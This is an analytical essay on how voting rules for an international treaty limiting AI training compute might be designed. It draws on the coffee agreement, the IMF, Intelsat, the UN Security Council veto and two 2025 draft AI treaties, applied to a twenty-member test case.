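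Within each group, countries that traded more coffee had more votes. Brazil accounted for about half of world production and the United States for half of world imports, according to *The International Coffee Agreement* by Bilder, a lawyer on the American delegation. Bilder thought governments were often willing to accept weighted votes in economic agreements because the weights reflected each country's stake.

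The United States had at least 400 of the importers' 1,000 votes, and 334 were enough to block a decision, so it had a veto even though the rule formally protected importers as a group. The Senate Finance Committee's *Coffee* (1965) recommended the agreement partly for this reason. In the test case, a compute treaty that weighted votes by computing capacity within each group would also give the United States and China a veto each, because the United States holds more than nine-tenths of the developed states' capacity and China holds more than four-fifths of the developing states'.

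The coffee council actually voted on its quotas and could recover quickly when a vote failed. In 1963 frost and drought destroyed part of Brazil's crop, and prices rose. In November a proposal to raise the quota by 2.25% failed by 25 votes. In February 1964 the members raised it by 5%, and further changes over the next four months brought the total increase to about 3 million bags on an initial quota of 45.7 million. Bates and Lien (1984), in *A Note on the International Coffee Agreement*, studied the quota allocations of 1982, some of which also failed.

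American senators disagreed about why the members had changed their minds. The committee's majority praised the exporters for acting responsibly. Five dissenting senators pointed out that the increase came only after Congress had threatened to withhold the laws needed to carry out the agreement. They also complained that the United States consumed half of the coffee but had only a fifth of the combined votes, and that it had to persuade two-thirds of the exporters to accept a lower price. An earlier Senate Finance Committee report, from 1964, contains a provision that would have required the president to withdraw the United States from the agreement if the council failed to correct the quotas within 30 days of a formal complaint about prices.

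The voting rule also favoured whichever group preferred the outcome of a failed vote. If the council set no annual quota, exporters could sell as much as they liked, which gave importers a strong position each autumn. Once a quota was in force, it stayed unless both groups agreed to change it, so the advantage passed to exporters who wanted high prices.

The 1968 agreement also counted exporters and importers separately to decide whether it could take effect. According to the United Nations, it could do so on 1 October 1968 only if at least twenty exporting and ten importing countries had joined, with 80% of the votes in each group. An importer with 40% of its group's votes could therefore have blocked the agreement by staying out. A similar condition could suit a compute treaty, because neither leading AI state would have to accept the limit before the other did.

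### The seabed chambers

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. President Reagan refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provided for the authority, partly because he thought the United States would have too little influence over the authority's decisions. In 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules to meet American and other objections.

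The authority's council now has 36 members, who vote in several chambers, including ones for large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, major exporters and developing countries. Forethought describes the rule for important decisions as two-thirds of the council plus a majority in each chamber. The 1994 text is slightly more permissive, since a chamber blocks a decision only if a majority of its members vote against it. The text also guarantees the United States a seat in the consumers' chamber if it joins. That chamber has four members, so the United States would need the votes of two others to block a decision there.

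The United States still has not ratified the convention. The Clinton administration accepted the new voting rules and signed the 1994 agreement, and the obstacle since then has been the Senate. A treaty needs two-thirds of the votes there, so 34 senators can block it, and in 2012, 34 declared their opposition. Forethought's suggestion that the authority lost the United States by refusing to adopt weighted voting is therefore doubtful.

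Many opponents objected to things that no voting rule could fix. They did not want American companies to need an international body's permission to mine, and they disliked a clause that would make countries share revenue from oil and gas far offshore. The United States also lost little by staying out, because it treats the convention's navigation rules as customary law and nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, without waiting for the authority.

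A compute treaty would also need the Senate's consent. Even if a voting rule satisfied an American president, 34 senators might still block the treaty, especially if they objected to any foreign control over AI companies. But the United States could lose more by staying out than it did with the seabed treaty, because China might then train AI models without a limit too.

### The test case

In the twenty-member body, the 1990 rule requires 14 votes, including at least five of the eight developed states and seven of the twelve developing ones. If computing capacity replaces consumption in the 1987 rule, a cut needs 14 votes from members that together hold at least half of that capacity.

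| Line-up | Votes for | Developed states in favour | Developing states in favour | 1990 rule | Compute share in favour | 1987 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: United States opposed | 19 | 7 of 8 | 12 of 12 | passes | 26% | fails |
| B: China opposed | 19 | 8 of 8 | 11 of 12 | passes | 84% | passes |
| C: ten developing states opposed | 10 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 12 | fails | about 97% | fails |
| D: United States and five other developed states opposed | 14 | 2 of 8 | 12 of 12 | fails | 19% to 23% | fails |

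The 1990 rule produces a different result from a plain requirement of 14 votes only in line-up D. It protects developed states when most of them agree, but not a leading AI state that stands alone.

The 1987 rule gives the United States a veto, because the other members together hold less than half of the capacity. China has no veto and loses in line-up B. No country dominated CFCs to this degree, so the consumption test protected the big users as a group. Because computing capacity is so concentrated, the same wording would produce a treaty that China would almost certainly reject.

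In line-up C, a cut that both leading AI states want fails under the 1990 rule. Five of the ten objectors would have to change sides for it to pass. Supporters could try to persuade them with payments modelled on the Multilateral Fund, for example for access to advanced models or for computing centres that stay below the limit. The payments might need to be generous, and they would give other developing states a reason to object next time. But the United States and China together could probably afford to win over five small states, if they agreed on how to split the cost.

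### Separating states with and without frontier AI

Dividing states into developed and developing suited the ozone talks because it matched the main disagreement, over who should pay for the transition. In AI, the main split may instead be between the few states whose companies build the most advanced systems and everyone else. A wealthy country without such companies could have more in common with a poor one than with the United States.

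If only the United States and China counted as frontier states, a majority of their group would require both of them. Each would have a veto, and the cut would fail in all four line-ups. If the group also included the three medium-sized states, three votes out of five would be enough. The cut would then pass in A and B, but it would pass in D only if just one of the medium-sized states sided with the United States.

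The result therefore depends heavily on which states belong to the frontier group, and negotiators would fight over membership. They could set a numerical threshold, as the Montreal Protocol did when it used 0.3 kilograms of consumption per person as part of its test for Article 5. A compute treaty might count every state in which a company has trained a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A government could then join the smaller and more powerful group by sponsoring a large training run, so the rule would encourage the activity the treaty is meant to limit. A fixed list of states would avoid this problem but would go out of date as new developers appeared.

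### Whether the leading AI states would join

The 1990 rule would make it much easier for the United States to block a cut. It needs six allies under a plain 14-vote rule, but only three of the seven other developed states under a double majority. If each of those seven sides with it half the time, independently of the others, and no developing state ever does, the United States finds enough allies about 6% of the time under the plain rule and about 77% of the time under the double majority.

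China gains less. To block a cut, it needs five of the eleven other developing states instead of six, and on the same assumptions its chance of success rises from 50% to 73%. These figures are only a guide, because real governments influence one another. Even so, a double majority helps the leading state in the smaller group more, and China would surely point this out during the negotiations.

This rule may be an attractive compromise for a government that wants the limit to keep pace with better algorithms. Its rival cannot block a cut alone, and its own group gives it some protection (a lower *c* in the joining condition than under a plain qualified majority). The Trump administration is unlikely to find the rule attractive, because five of the seven other developed states, together with most developing states, could impose a limit on American companies. China could be more willing, because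 developing states have more reason to side with it in disputes over access to technology, but it would still have to accept that it could be outvoted 19 to 1.

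## Weighted votes: the IMF model and votes based on computing capacity

Weighted voting can protect a state from losing 19 to 1, because one member may have more votes than the other nineteen together. The best-known example is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. The United States has enough votes there to block the most important decisions. If a compute body weighted votes by computing capacity instead of money, the threshold would determine whether the United States could decide everything alone or would need China's agreement. This is the first rule under which the cut passes in line-up C, where both leading AI states want it and ten developing states object.

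### How the IMF counts votes

Each of the IMF's 191 members has a quota, the sum of money it commits to the Fund. The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights, a unit of account whose value depends on five major currencies, and gives a member one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights of its quota. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes. The IMF's treaty used to set this number at 250, so basic votes became a smaller share of all votes as quotas grew. An amendment, set out in a Parliament of Australia document, instead divides 5.502% of all votes equally among the members.

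This comes to about 1,450 basic votes each. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) lists every member's total. Nauru has 1,480 votes, almost all of them basic, and Japan has 309,657.

Ordinary decisions, such as approving a loan, need half of the votes, and more important ones need a special majority. According to a table by the IMF, setting the interest rate on special drawing rights takes 70% of the total voting power, and expelling a member or amending the treaty takes 85%. Amendments also need the consent of three-fifths of the members. Any change in quotas also takes 85%, according to the treaty text that Justice Canada publishes.

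The United States held 16.49% of IMF votes in September 2026, ahead of Japan with 6.14% and China with 6.08%, according to the HK01 commentary *世行行長美國定、IMF總裁歐洲定 布雷頓森林體系裡中國拿到什麼* (2026). The other 190 members together hold 83.51%, so they cannot pass a decision that requires 85% without the United States. No other member can block such a decision alone.

### Why a share of the votes is not a share of the power

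A member's influence also depends on how often its votes make the difference. To measure this, researchers list every combination of members that might vote yes. With *n* members there are 2ⁿ combinations, including the one in which nobody does. A combination wins if its votes reach the threshold, and a member is critical to a winning combination that would lose without it. If *η*ᵢ is the number of winning combinations to which member *i* is critical, then

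absolute Banzhaf index of *i* = *η*ᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

normalised Banzhaf index of *i* = *η*ᵢ / (*η*₁ + *η*₂ + … + *η*ₙ)

The absolute index is the probability that member *i* decides the outcome if every other member votes yes or no with equal chance. The normalised index turns these numbers into shares that add up to 100%. Coleman's power of a body to act measures how easily the whole body can pass anything:

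power to act = number of winning combinations / 2ⁿ

Suppose three members have 50, 30 and 20 votes, and a proposal needs 51. Three of the eight possible combinations win: the first member with the second, the first with the third, and all three together. The first member is critical to all three winning combinations and the other two are critical to one each, so their normalised indices are 60%, 20% and 20%. The second member has 50% more votes than the third but the same power. The body's power to act is 3/8, or 37.5%.

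If the threshold rises to 75, only two combinations win, and both include the first and second members. Those two members each have 50% of the power, the third has none, and the power to act falls to 25%. Luxembourg was in the third member's position from 1958 to 1972, when, as Petróczy notes, it had a vote in the Council of what is now the European Union but could never affect the result.

Petróczy calculated the normalised index for the IMF's members at every threshold from 50% to 87%.

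| Measure | United States | Japan | China | Germany | Brazil | Nauru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 5.31% | 2.22% | 0.03% |
| Power at a 50% threshold | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 4.84% | 2.05% | 0.03% |
| Power at an 85% threshold | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.58% | 0.05% |

At a 50% threshold, the United States has considerably more power than its share of the votes, and the other large members have slightly less. Power and votes match best at a threshold of 58% or 59%, depending on the measure used. At 58%, the American index is 16.93%, and no member's power differs from its votes by more than about 3%. But only 26.16% of combinations of members can pass a proposal at that threshold, compared with about half at 50%. Petróczy recommends that governments negotiate over the threshold as well as the votes, which seems sensible, since the threshold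 is usually easier to change than the votes.

The United States and Japan have the same score in the 85% row, although only the United States can block alone. This is because the index counts every combination of members as equally likely, as if each member voted by tossing a coin. Combinations with 85% of the votes are then extremely rare, and nearly all of them only just reach the threshold. They would fall below it without Japan's 6.14%, so Japan is critical to almost all of them. The United States is critical to every one, including those with more than about 91% of the votes, which would still pass without Japan. These are too few to change the second decimal place.

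Petróczy attributes the fall in the American power index partly to large coalitions that can win without the United States. That cannot explain the fall at the 85% threshold, where no such coalition exists. The index falls there because other members become nearly as critical as the United States.

Near-unanimous combinations of members matter far more in practice than in the Banzhaf index. The IMF's executive board seeks consensus and seldom takes formal votes, as Forethought notes, so a proposal often has nearly everyone's support by the time the board decides. The United States can block a proposal that the other 190 members support, but Japan can't. The index is useful for comparing thresholds, but a government that wants to know whether it can block a decision should look at its share of the votes.

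### Compute weights in the test case

In the test case, the United States has 74% of computing capacity, China 16%, the three medium-sized states 6% and the fifteen small states 4%. If votes are proportional to these shares, the voting threshold determines who can pass a cut.

| Threshold | Who can pass a cut | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 74% | the United States alone | fails | passes | passes | fails |
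| above 74%, up to 84% | the United States with China or enough others | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| above 84%, up to 90% | the United States and China together | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| above 90% | the United States and China with enough others | fails | fails | passes up to 97% | fails |

With a 50% threshold the cut passes in B and C, and with an 85% threshold it passes only in C. The ten objectors in C have less than 3% of the votes, too few to block the cut at either threshold. The Montreal Protocol's original consumption test also took account of size, but it applied in addition to a vote with one vote per state, in which the ten could still have blocked the cut.

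If the threshold for passing a decision is 74% of the votes or lower, the United States decides the result alone and has 100% of the power on the Banzhaf index. The other nineteen members are in the position Luxembourg once held, with votes that can never change the result. They would in effect be signing a treaty that lets the United States set their compute limits.

With an 80% threshold, the United States needs six more percentage points, which it can get from China or from the smaller members, who have ten between them. The United States has 42% of the power, China 22%, each medium-sized state 6% and each small state a little over 1%. The fifteen small states have 4% of the votes but 19% of the power, because the United States may need them when China refuses. About a third of all combinations of members can pass a proposal.

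At 85%, the smaller members lose all of this influence. The United States and China each have 50% of the power, as the two larger members did in the three-member example, and a quarter of the combinations of members can pass a proposal. The choice between 80% and 85% determines whether China can block a cut and whether any member other than the United States and China has a say. Negotiators would probably argue about this choice more than about anything else in the voting rule.

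Basic votes on the IMF's scale would hardly change this. If the body divided 5.502% of the votes equally and the rest by capacity, the United States would have 70.2% and China 15.4%. Each could still block a cut that required 85% of the votes, and together they would still have just enough votes to pass one. A small state's share would rise from 0.27% to 0.53%.

Because computing capacity is so concentrated, larger basic votes would give small states more of the votes but make it hard to protect China and still pass decisions easily. If the body divided half of the votes equally, the United States would have 39.5%, China 10.5% and each small state about 2.6%. The United States could block a cut alone under a two-thirds threshold, but China would need a threshold of about 90%, which would also let any four small states block one.

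### What to base the votes on

Computing capacity is the obvious basis for weighting votes, since the members with the most capacity would lose the most from a strict limit and matter most to its success. But weighting votes this way would reward governments for building data centres. The limit applies only to single training runs, so a state could gain votes by expanding its total capacity without breaking the treaty. The extra chips would also make it easier to break the treaty later.

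The shares could change quickly. If American capacity doubled while everyone else's stayed the same, the American share would rise from 74% to just over 85%. At an 85% threshold, the United States could then set the limit alone, and China would have lost its power to block changes without any vote. China could prevent this only by building as fast as the United States. An agreement meant to slow the race could therefore give both governments a new reason to build computing capacity faster.

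Members would also have to agree on how much capacity each one has. On Epoch AI's incomplete count, China's share of frontier AI chips could be from about 5.5% to 22%, depending on how many of the chips with small or unknown owners are Chinese. A member needs more than 15% of the votes to block a decision that requires 85%, so the available data isn't enough to tell whether China could block decisions on its own. The treaty would also need a rule for whether the votes for an American company's data centre in the Gulf go to the owner's country or the host's.

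Allocating votes by chip count might help inspectors find chips, because a government would have to declare all its chips to get its full share of votes. The government would still have a reason to hide any chips it meant to use for a forbidden training run, since a few hidden chips may be more valuable to it than the votes they would bring.

Economic output, or GDP, is easier to measure than computing capacity and harder to inflate. The HK01 commentary, first published on the social network WeChat, gives rough estimates that China had about 16.9% of world GDP in 2025 and that the American economy was about one and a half times as large. If every country joined and votes followed GDP, the United States and China would each have more than 15% of the votes and could block a decision at an 85% threshold, though China would have little margin. GDP weights would lack the main advantage of compute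 weights, because the two states would together have only about 42% of the votes and would need many others to pass a cut they both wanted.

Weighting votes by population would suit China and India but not the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. Weighting them by financial contribution is more realistic. ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, does this. Forethought reports that the European Union has 45.6% of the votes and that the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea have about 9.1% each. The United States and China have therefore accepted a body in which another member has five times as many votes as either of them. But ITER requires unanimity for its budget, new members and amendments, and an experimental reactor threatens neither country's security.

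Contributions would also be a poor measure of what states have at stake in a compute limit. The body's main expense would be inspections, which would cost little compared with the data centres they covered. A rich government could buy a large share of the votes cheaply unless the treaty capped each member's contribution.

### How hard it is to change the weights

Weights go out of date, and the IMF's experience suggests that members find it very hard to correct them. The governors must review quotas at least every five years. In December 2010 they agreed on a package that would give countries such as Brazil, China and Mexico more say. According to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014), key parts of the package had to be accepted by three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes. Those parts therefore needed US approval, which Congress gave only after more than five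 years, as Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform* reports. The reform of the executive board took effect on 26 January 2016.

The next increase has stalled even though it would not change anyone's share. In December 2023 the governors proposed raising every quota by 50%, which can take effect only if members with at least 85% of all quotas consent. By late October 2025, 132 members had consented, including China, Japan, Russia and Iran, but they had only 72.78% of the quotas, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not consented, and because it has about 17% of the quotas, the increase cannot take effect without it.

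In April 2026 the IMF's managing director said she was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans*). The IMF extended the deadline again in May.

Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, describe the next review, in 2028, as the first chance since 2010 to change vote shares significantly. They expect members to consider the review illegitimate if it leaves the shares and the quota formula unchanged. They name American and Japanese reluctance to give China a larger role as a main obstacle to change.

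The formula dates from 2008 and gives GDP 50% of the weight, openness to the world economy 30%, economic variability 15% and currency reserves 5%. In its *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms*, the IMF (2026) acknowledges that members disagree about whether the formula still works. They have agreed to develop a new one, but also to avoid "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review.

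Gradual change is reasonable for a lender, because economies grow by a few per cent a year. Computing capacity can change much faster. If a compute body took 18 years to redistribute its votes, they would bear little relation to members' actual capacity for most of that time. The underlying problem is that the members who would lose votes can block the change. A treaty could avoid this by recalculating the votes every year from a fixed formula, without a decision by the members. But each government would have to accept in advance that it might lose its power to block decisions, and neither leading AI state is likely to do so.

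Parity between groups would be more stable. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the part of the World Bank Group that insures foreign investments against political risks, adjusts its votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals, according to Forethought. If a compute body gave each group half of the votes and divided them within the group by computing capacity, the United States would have about 46% of all votes in the test case and China 42%. Any threshold from 58% to 87% would let either country block a cut alone and let the two pass one together. American data centres would no longer dilute China's votes, because the two countries would be in different groups.

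### Intelsat

Weighted voting has also helped bring a technological leader into an organisation it did not strictly need. Intelsat ran a global system of communications satellites from 1964 to 2001. Forethought explains that the United States could have built such a system on its own, but was willing to give up some control in exchange for the good publicity of an international organisation. The other founders were mostly Western countries, and the Soviet Union was not a member.

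Under the first agreements, which lasted until 1973, votes depended on each country's international telephone traffic and its domestic traffic over more than 2,000 kilometres. New members together could receive at most 17% of the votes, so the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

The United States still could not decide everything alone. On fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets, prices and satellite launches, the governing committee first sought unanimity. If that failed, a proposal needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total, which was impossible without some European support. If the members were still divided after 60 days, the additional share fell to 8.5% for decisions about the satellites, the budget, contracts and launches. The United States could reach 8.5% without any European votes, so the Europeans could delay these decisions and bargain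 over them but could not block them permanently.

The committee settled most matters without a vote. In 1973 permanent agreements replaced the first ones and tied each member's votes to its use of the satellites. They limited the United States, the largest user, to 40% of the votes regardless of its use, so it gave up its majority after nine years.

In the test case, China would take Europe's place under the Intelsat rule. Members other than the United States and China have 10% of the capacity, which is below the initial threshold of 12.5% but above the 8.5% threshold that applies after 60 days. The cut would therefore fail at first in line-up B and pass once the threshold dropped. It would pass immediately in C and always fail in A and D. At the threefold rate, the limit would loosen by a factor of only 1.2 during the 60 days, so the delay would do little harm.

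China is very unlikely to accept these terms. The Europeans were American allies and had no satellite system of their own, whereas China has its own AI developers and would see that the rule was designed to overrule it after two months. Its position is closer to the Soviet Union's. The rule could suit a compute agreement among the United States and its allies, but that agreement would leave out China, the country whose restraint the United States most wants.

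In an overview, Forethought lists Intelsat among the most interesting precedents for governments jointly developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. It tentatively concludes that weighted voting would be feasible among Western allies, but adds that governments may accept weighted votes only where members pay in substantial sums, as they probably would in a joint AI project.

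Members of a joint project such as Intelsat get a share in something valuable. Even a country with few votes in Intelsat could make telephone calls by satellite. A compute limit instead requires its members to give something up, and a small state could enjoy much of the benefit without joining.

### Objections from developing states

Developing countries have campaigned against weighted voting since the 1960s. According to Forethought, their main complaint about the IMF and the World Bank is that they have too few votes, so the two institutions attach loan conditions that suit creditors better than borrowers. The G-24, a group of developing countries that coordinates its positions on international finance, calls for "timely and meaningful progress" in the next quota review in its *2026 Spring Meetings Final Communique* (2026).

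China makes a similar complaint. According to The Business Times' *China's funding of development institutions up sharply*, China's share of the World Bank is around 6%, less than half the share suggested by the bank's own economic formula. American and other Western officials reply that members have not agreed on a redistribution and that China lacks transparency. The first reason is weak because these officials' governments are among those withholding agreement.

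Politics may also influence the weights. Petróczy summarises a study by Clark of the votes at both institutions between 1951 and 2010, which found that a country's military alliances and social networks, as well as its economy, affected its share. Politics could similarly influence a formula for computing capacity, for instance through the choice of which chips count as advanced.

Defenders of weighted voting argue that it keeps the largest contributors involved, and that poor countries would lose more if those contributors left. Some developing countries seem to have accepted this, since they kept supporting weighted votes in development banks and commodity agreements while opposing them elsewhere. Zamora, whose 1980 article Forethought draws on, found that organisations with weighted votes were the most efficient and relied most on consensus. One reason he gave was that their well-defined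 tasks did not threaten individual members. A compute limit is also well defined, but it could threaten a member that hopes to develop its own advanced AI.

The argument about contributors is also harder to apply to AI. A poor country gets loans from the IMF in return for accepting a small vote. In the test case, the eleven small developing states have about 3% of the votes under compute weights, and at thresholds from 84% to 90% these votes never affect a decision. These states would need some other reason to join, such as access to chips or a share of the benefits from advanced models. Parity between the groups would raise their combined votes to about 8%, but they still could not affect a decision under an 85% threshold.

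Rapkin and Strand, whose proposals Petróczy also reviews, recommend that the IMF require a majority of member states as well as a majority of the weighted votes. This would directly address the complaint. But in a compute body it would let the ten objectors in line-up C block the cut again, since a vote of 10 to 10 is not a majority. The leading AI states could reasonably object that they had accepted weighted voting to avoid this result.

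Weighted votes at least make inequality explicit. Steinberg argued that powerful states invisibly weight decisions under consensus. A small state may prefer a published share of the votes to private pressure, but under weighted voting it could easily face both.

### Whether the leading AI states would join

Compute weights suit only the United States at thresholds up to 74%. Its *c* in the joining condition is zero, because it never has to obey a limit it opposes. China would bear all the risk, including that the United States might raise the limit whenever an American company needed more computation. China could accept this only if it expected American leaders always to want strict limits.

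At an 85% threshold, *c* is zero for both states, as it is under consensus, but no third member can block a revision. The drawback is that the other eighteen members lose their influence over revisions.

China's record suggests that it does not object to weighted votes in principle. It has stayed in the IMF with 6.08% of the votes and no power to block decisions alone, and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it led the effort to found, weights votes by contributions. But the IMF cannot restrict what China builds. In a body that could limit China's AI developers, China would probably insist on a right to block cuts to the limit, whatever the next count of chips showed.

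## Vetoes for the United States, China and other great powers

Weighted votes would protect China only while its share of computing capacity stayed high enough, whereas a veto given to China by name in the treaty would be permanent, however many data centres American companies built. Five states have had such a veto in the UN Security Council since 1945. Scher and colleagues propose a compute body in which only the United States and China would start with a veto.

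### The Security Council's rule

The Security Council has fifteen members. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France are permanent members, and the UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Decisions on non-procedural matters need nine votes and fail if any permanent member votes against them. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the council has long accepted that an abstention is not a veto. A permanent member can therefore let a resolution pass without supporting it, much as a government can under consensus.

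The five permanent members need the votes of at least four elected members to pass a resolution, so seven elected members can block one together. How much more power a permanent member has than an elected member depends on the index used. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, gives a ratio of about 10 to 1 on the Banzhaf index. The ratio is about 100 to 1 on the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often a member's vote completes a winning coalition when members join in random order. It is about 2.5 to 1 on the Deegan-Packel index, which counts only winning coalitions that need every one of their members. Abe points out that critics and defenders of a voting rule can each choose the index that suits them.

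In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, every member of the council had a veto on matters of substance, which by 1936 meant fifteen states. In 1945 the UN's founders reduced the number to five. At the San Francisco conference, the great powers told the smaller states that they could have a Charter with the veto or no Charter at all. Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, tore up a copy of the Charter to make the point. President Truman later wrote that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without a veto. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

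This is good evidence that a great power may insist on a veto, but weaker evidence that a veto is enough to persuade one to join. The United States would also have had a veto in the Council of the League of Nations, but the Senate kept it from joining.

### How often the veto has blocked action

By 30 October 2026, the Soviet Union and later Russia had cast 164 vetoes in the UN Security Council, the United States 95, Britain 32, China 23 and France 18. The countries that used the veto most changed as the council's majority changed. Until 1969 the United States cast no vetoes, because most of the council was on its side, and the Soviet Union cast 93% of the total. Then many former colonies joined the UN and often voted against the West. Between 1970 and 1991 the United States cast 56% of the vetoes. An American government that expected its allies to outvote China in a compute body might still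 want a veto in case the membership changed.

According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026), permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986. Russia cast four of the eight vetoes, the United States three and China one. In 2025 the United States vetoed two drafts on the war in Gaza, and Russia vetoed two amendments to a draft on Ukraine.

The council also adopted 46 resolutions in 2024, so it can still act when no permanent member objects. But the count of vetoes leaves out drafts that governments weaken, or never put to a vote, because they expect a veto. Security Council Report calls this the "pocket veto" and says it is very difficult to document. In January 2026 the council held an emergency meeting on the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. CIVICUS's *UN Security Council* reports that many members warned of a dangerous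 precedent but that no resolution followed.

Permanent members also use the veto to protect themselves. Peters notes in *The war in Ukraine and the curtailment of the veto* that Russia vetoed drafts about its own military activities in Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. The Charter partly guards against this by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain when the council votes on settling it peacefully. Members have ignored this clause for decades, and it does not cover sanctions or the use of force. In March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft resolution that would define who counts as a party.

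Voluntary restraint has not worked much better. A code of conduct that asks council members not to block action against mass atrocities has the support of 130 member states, but France and Britain are the only permanent members among them.

North Korea may be the closest parallel to a compute limit, because for years the great powers all wanted to contain a dangerous technology. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them several times up to 2017, with American, Chinese and Russian votes. In May 2022 Russia and China vetoed a further tightening. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, and the panel closed. The sanctions stayed in force, because lifting them would also have required the consent of all five permanent members. A compute body that could neither lower its limit nor renew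 its inspectors' mandate would be worse off, because its limit would in effect loosen every month.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed an exception to the veto. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan in June. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules could be punished, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

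Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect, then work out controls. He rejected any change to the veto. In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it never took effect.

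Stalin would probably have rejected the Baruch Plan even if it had left the veto alone, because the Soviet Union had other objections. The plan would have let foreign inspectors into the country and put its uranium under an authority with a Western majority, while the United States kept its bombs during the transition. By then, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, which his scientists tested in August 1949.

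Dean Acheson, who had led the committee behind an earlier version of the plan, later wrote that the punishment clause added nothing to a treaty and was almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance. He was probably right on both points. Punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would have meant war or the threat of war, and removing the veto would not have made that less dangerous.

The two sides came closer to agreement on routine work. In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted that the veto would not apply to the inspectors' daily operations. A compute treaty could make a similar distinction, giving the leading AI states a veto over changes to the limit but not over inspections.

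### Two drafts, two months apart

Two related drafts from 2025 treat vetoes in opposite ways. The first appeared in September with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues published the second in November. Both would ban large training runs and set up an agency, supervised by an executive council, to propose changes to the limit.

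| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states | the United States and China at first |
| Vote on a new limit | consensus for 24 hours, then a majority of those present and voting | consensus |
| Vetoes | none | one for each council member |
| Role of other parties | one vote each in a yearly conference that elects council members and sets policy | may recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years |
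| Who pays | all parties | council members |

The September draft keeps the Security Council's seats but drops its veto. If all fifteen members vote, eight votes can change the limit against the wishes of the United States and China. Ten members are enough for a quorum, so the ten elected members could meet without any of the great powers and cut the limit by six votes to four. They are unlikely to try, but a government that read the draft closely would probably object to the possibility.

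In the November draft, the council's own initiatives require consensus among all its members. The council can also delegate decisions to the agency, called the Coalition Technical Body, but each council member can veto what the agency does. A government that disliked one of the agency's changes but did not want to be responsible for blocking it could leave its veto unused. The draft does not define consensus, but the May 2026 *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls it "unanimous consensus", so abstaining may not be enough to let one of the council's own initiatives pass.

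Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for this design. First, they think decision-making power should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", since no agreement on AI would work without the United States and China. They expect such states to join only if an agreement suits their national security and economic interests. Second, they think an agreement is most responsive and flexible if few parties have to consent to a change. They also present consensus as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limit.

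This last argument applies to an open proposal to raise the limit, which either state could block, but not to the gradual loosening caused by better algorithms. A veto on cuts would allow that loosening to continue.

The drafters describe the November text as a new version of the September one. They say they moved away from a highly centralised authority towards a body that helps states coordinate, and left most of the verification to the United States, China and perhaps a few others. This explains why the agency became weaker but does not directly explain the vetoes. A plausible reason for the vetoes is that the United States and China would expect to control the rules if they carried out most of the inspections.

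### Inspections and violations in the November draft

The November draft's vetoes cover inspections and findings of violation as well as the compute limit. If governments suspect that a site is hiding forbidden work, they can ask for a challenge inspection, but the council must approve it by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which is more protection than Molotov asked for in 1946. The council also decides whether a state has violated the agreement. The draft doesn't require the accused state to abstain, so either government could block a finding against itself.

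*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a 2026 proposal to give institutions instead of states vetoes over the transfer and deployment of AI, describes the same weakness in nuclear controls. It notes that states with nuclear weapons or Security Council vetoes can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions, and it recommends safeguards to stop powerful actors from doing the same with AI. The obvious safeguard would be to bar states from voting on their own cases. This would work only with an independent panel or a council of more than two states, because in a council of two either state could convict the other on its own vote.

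Scher and colleagues compensate for the veto with measures that operate outside the council. The United States and China would each run their own verification, using their intelligence agencies, and the Coalition Technical Body would have to share all its information with both. A party with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could also take "Protective Actions", from cyberattacks on data centres to military strikes, without the council's permission. The council would review the action afterwards, but a council member that had carried it out could presumably veto any criticism.

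Baruch wanted states to punish violations together, with no veto. The November draft keeps the veto and lets states act alone. Great powers are more likely to accept this arrangement, and it might deter small states from cheating. Between the United States and China it would be much more dangerous, because the last resort after a blocked inspection would be an attack by one nuclear power on another.

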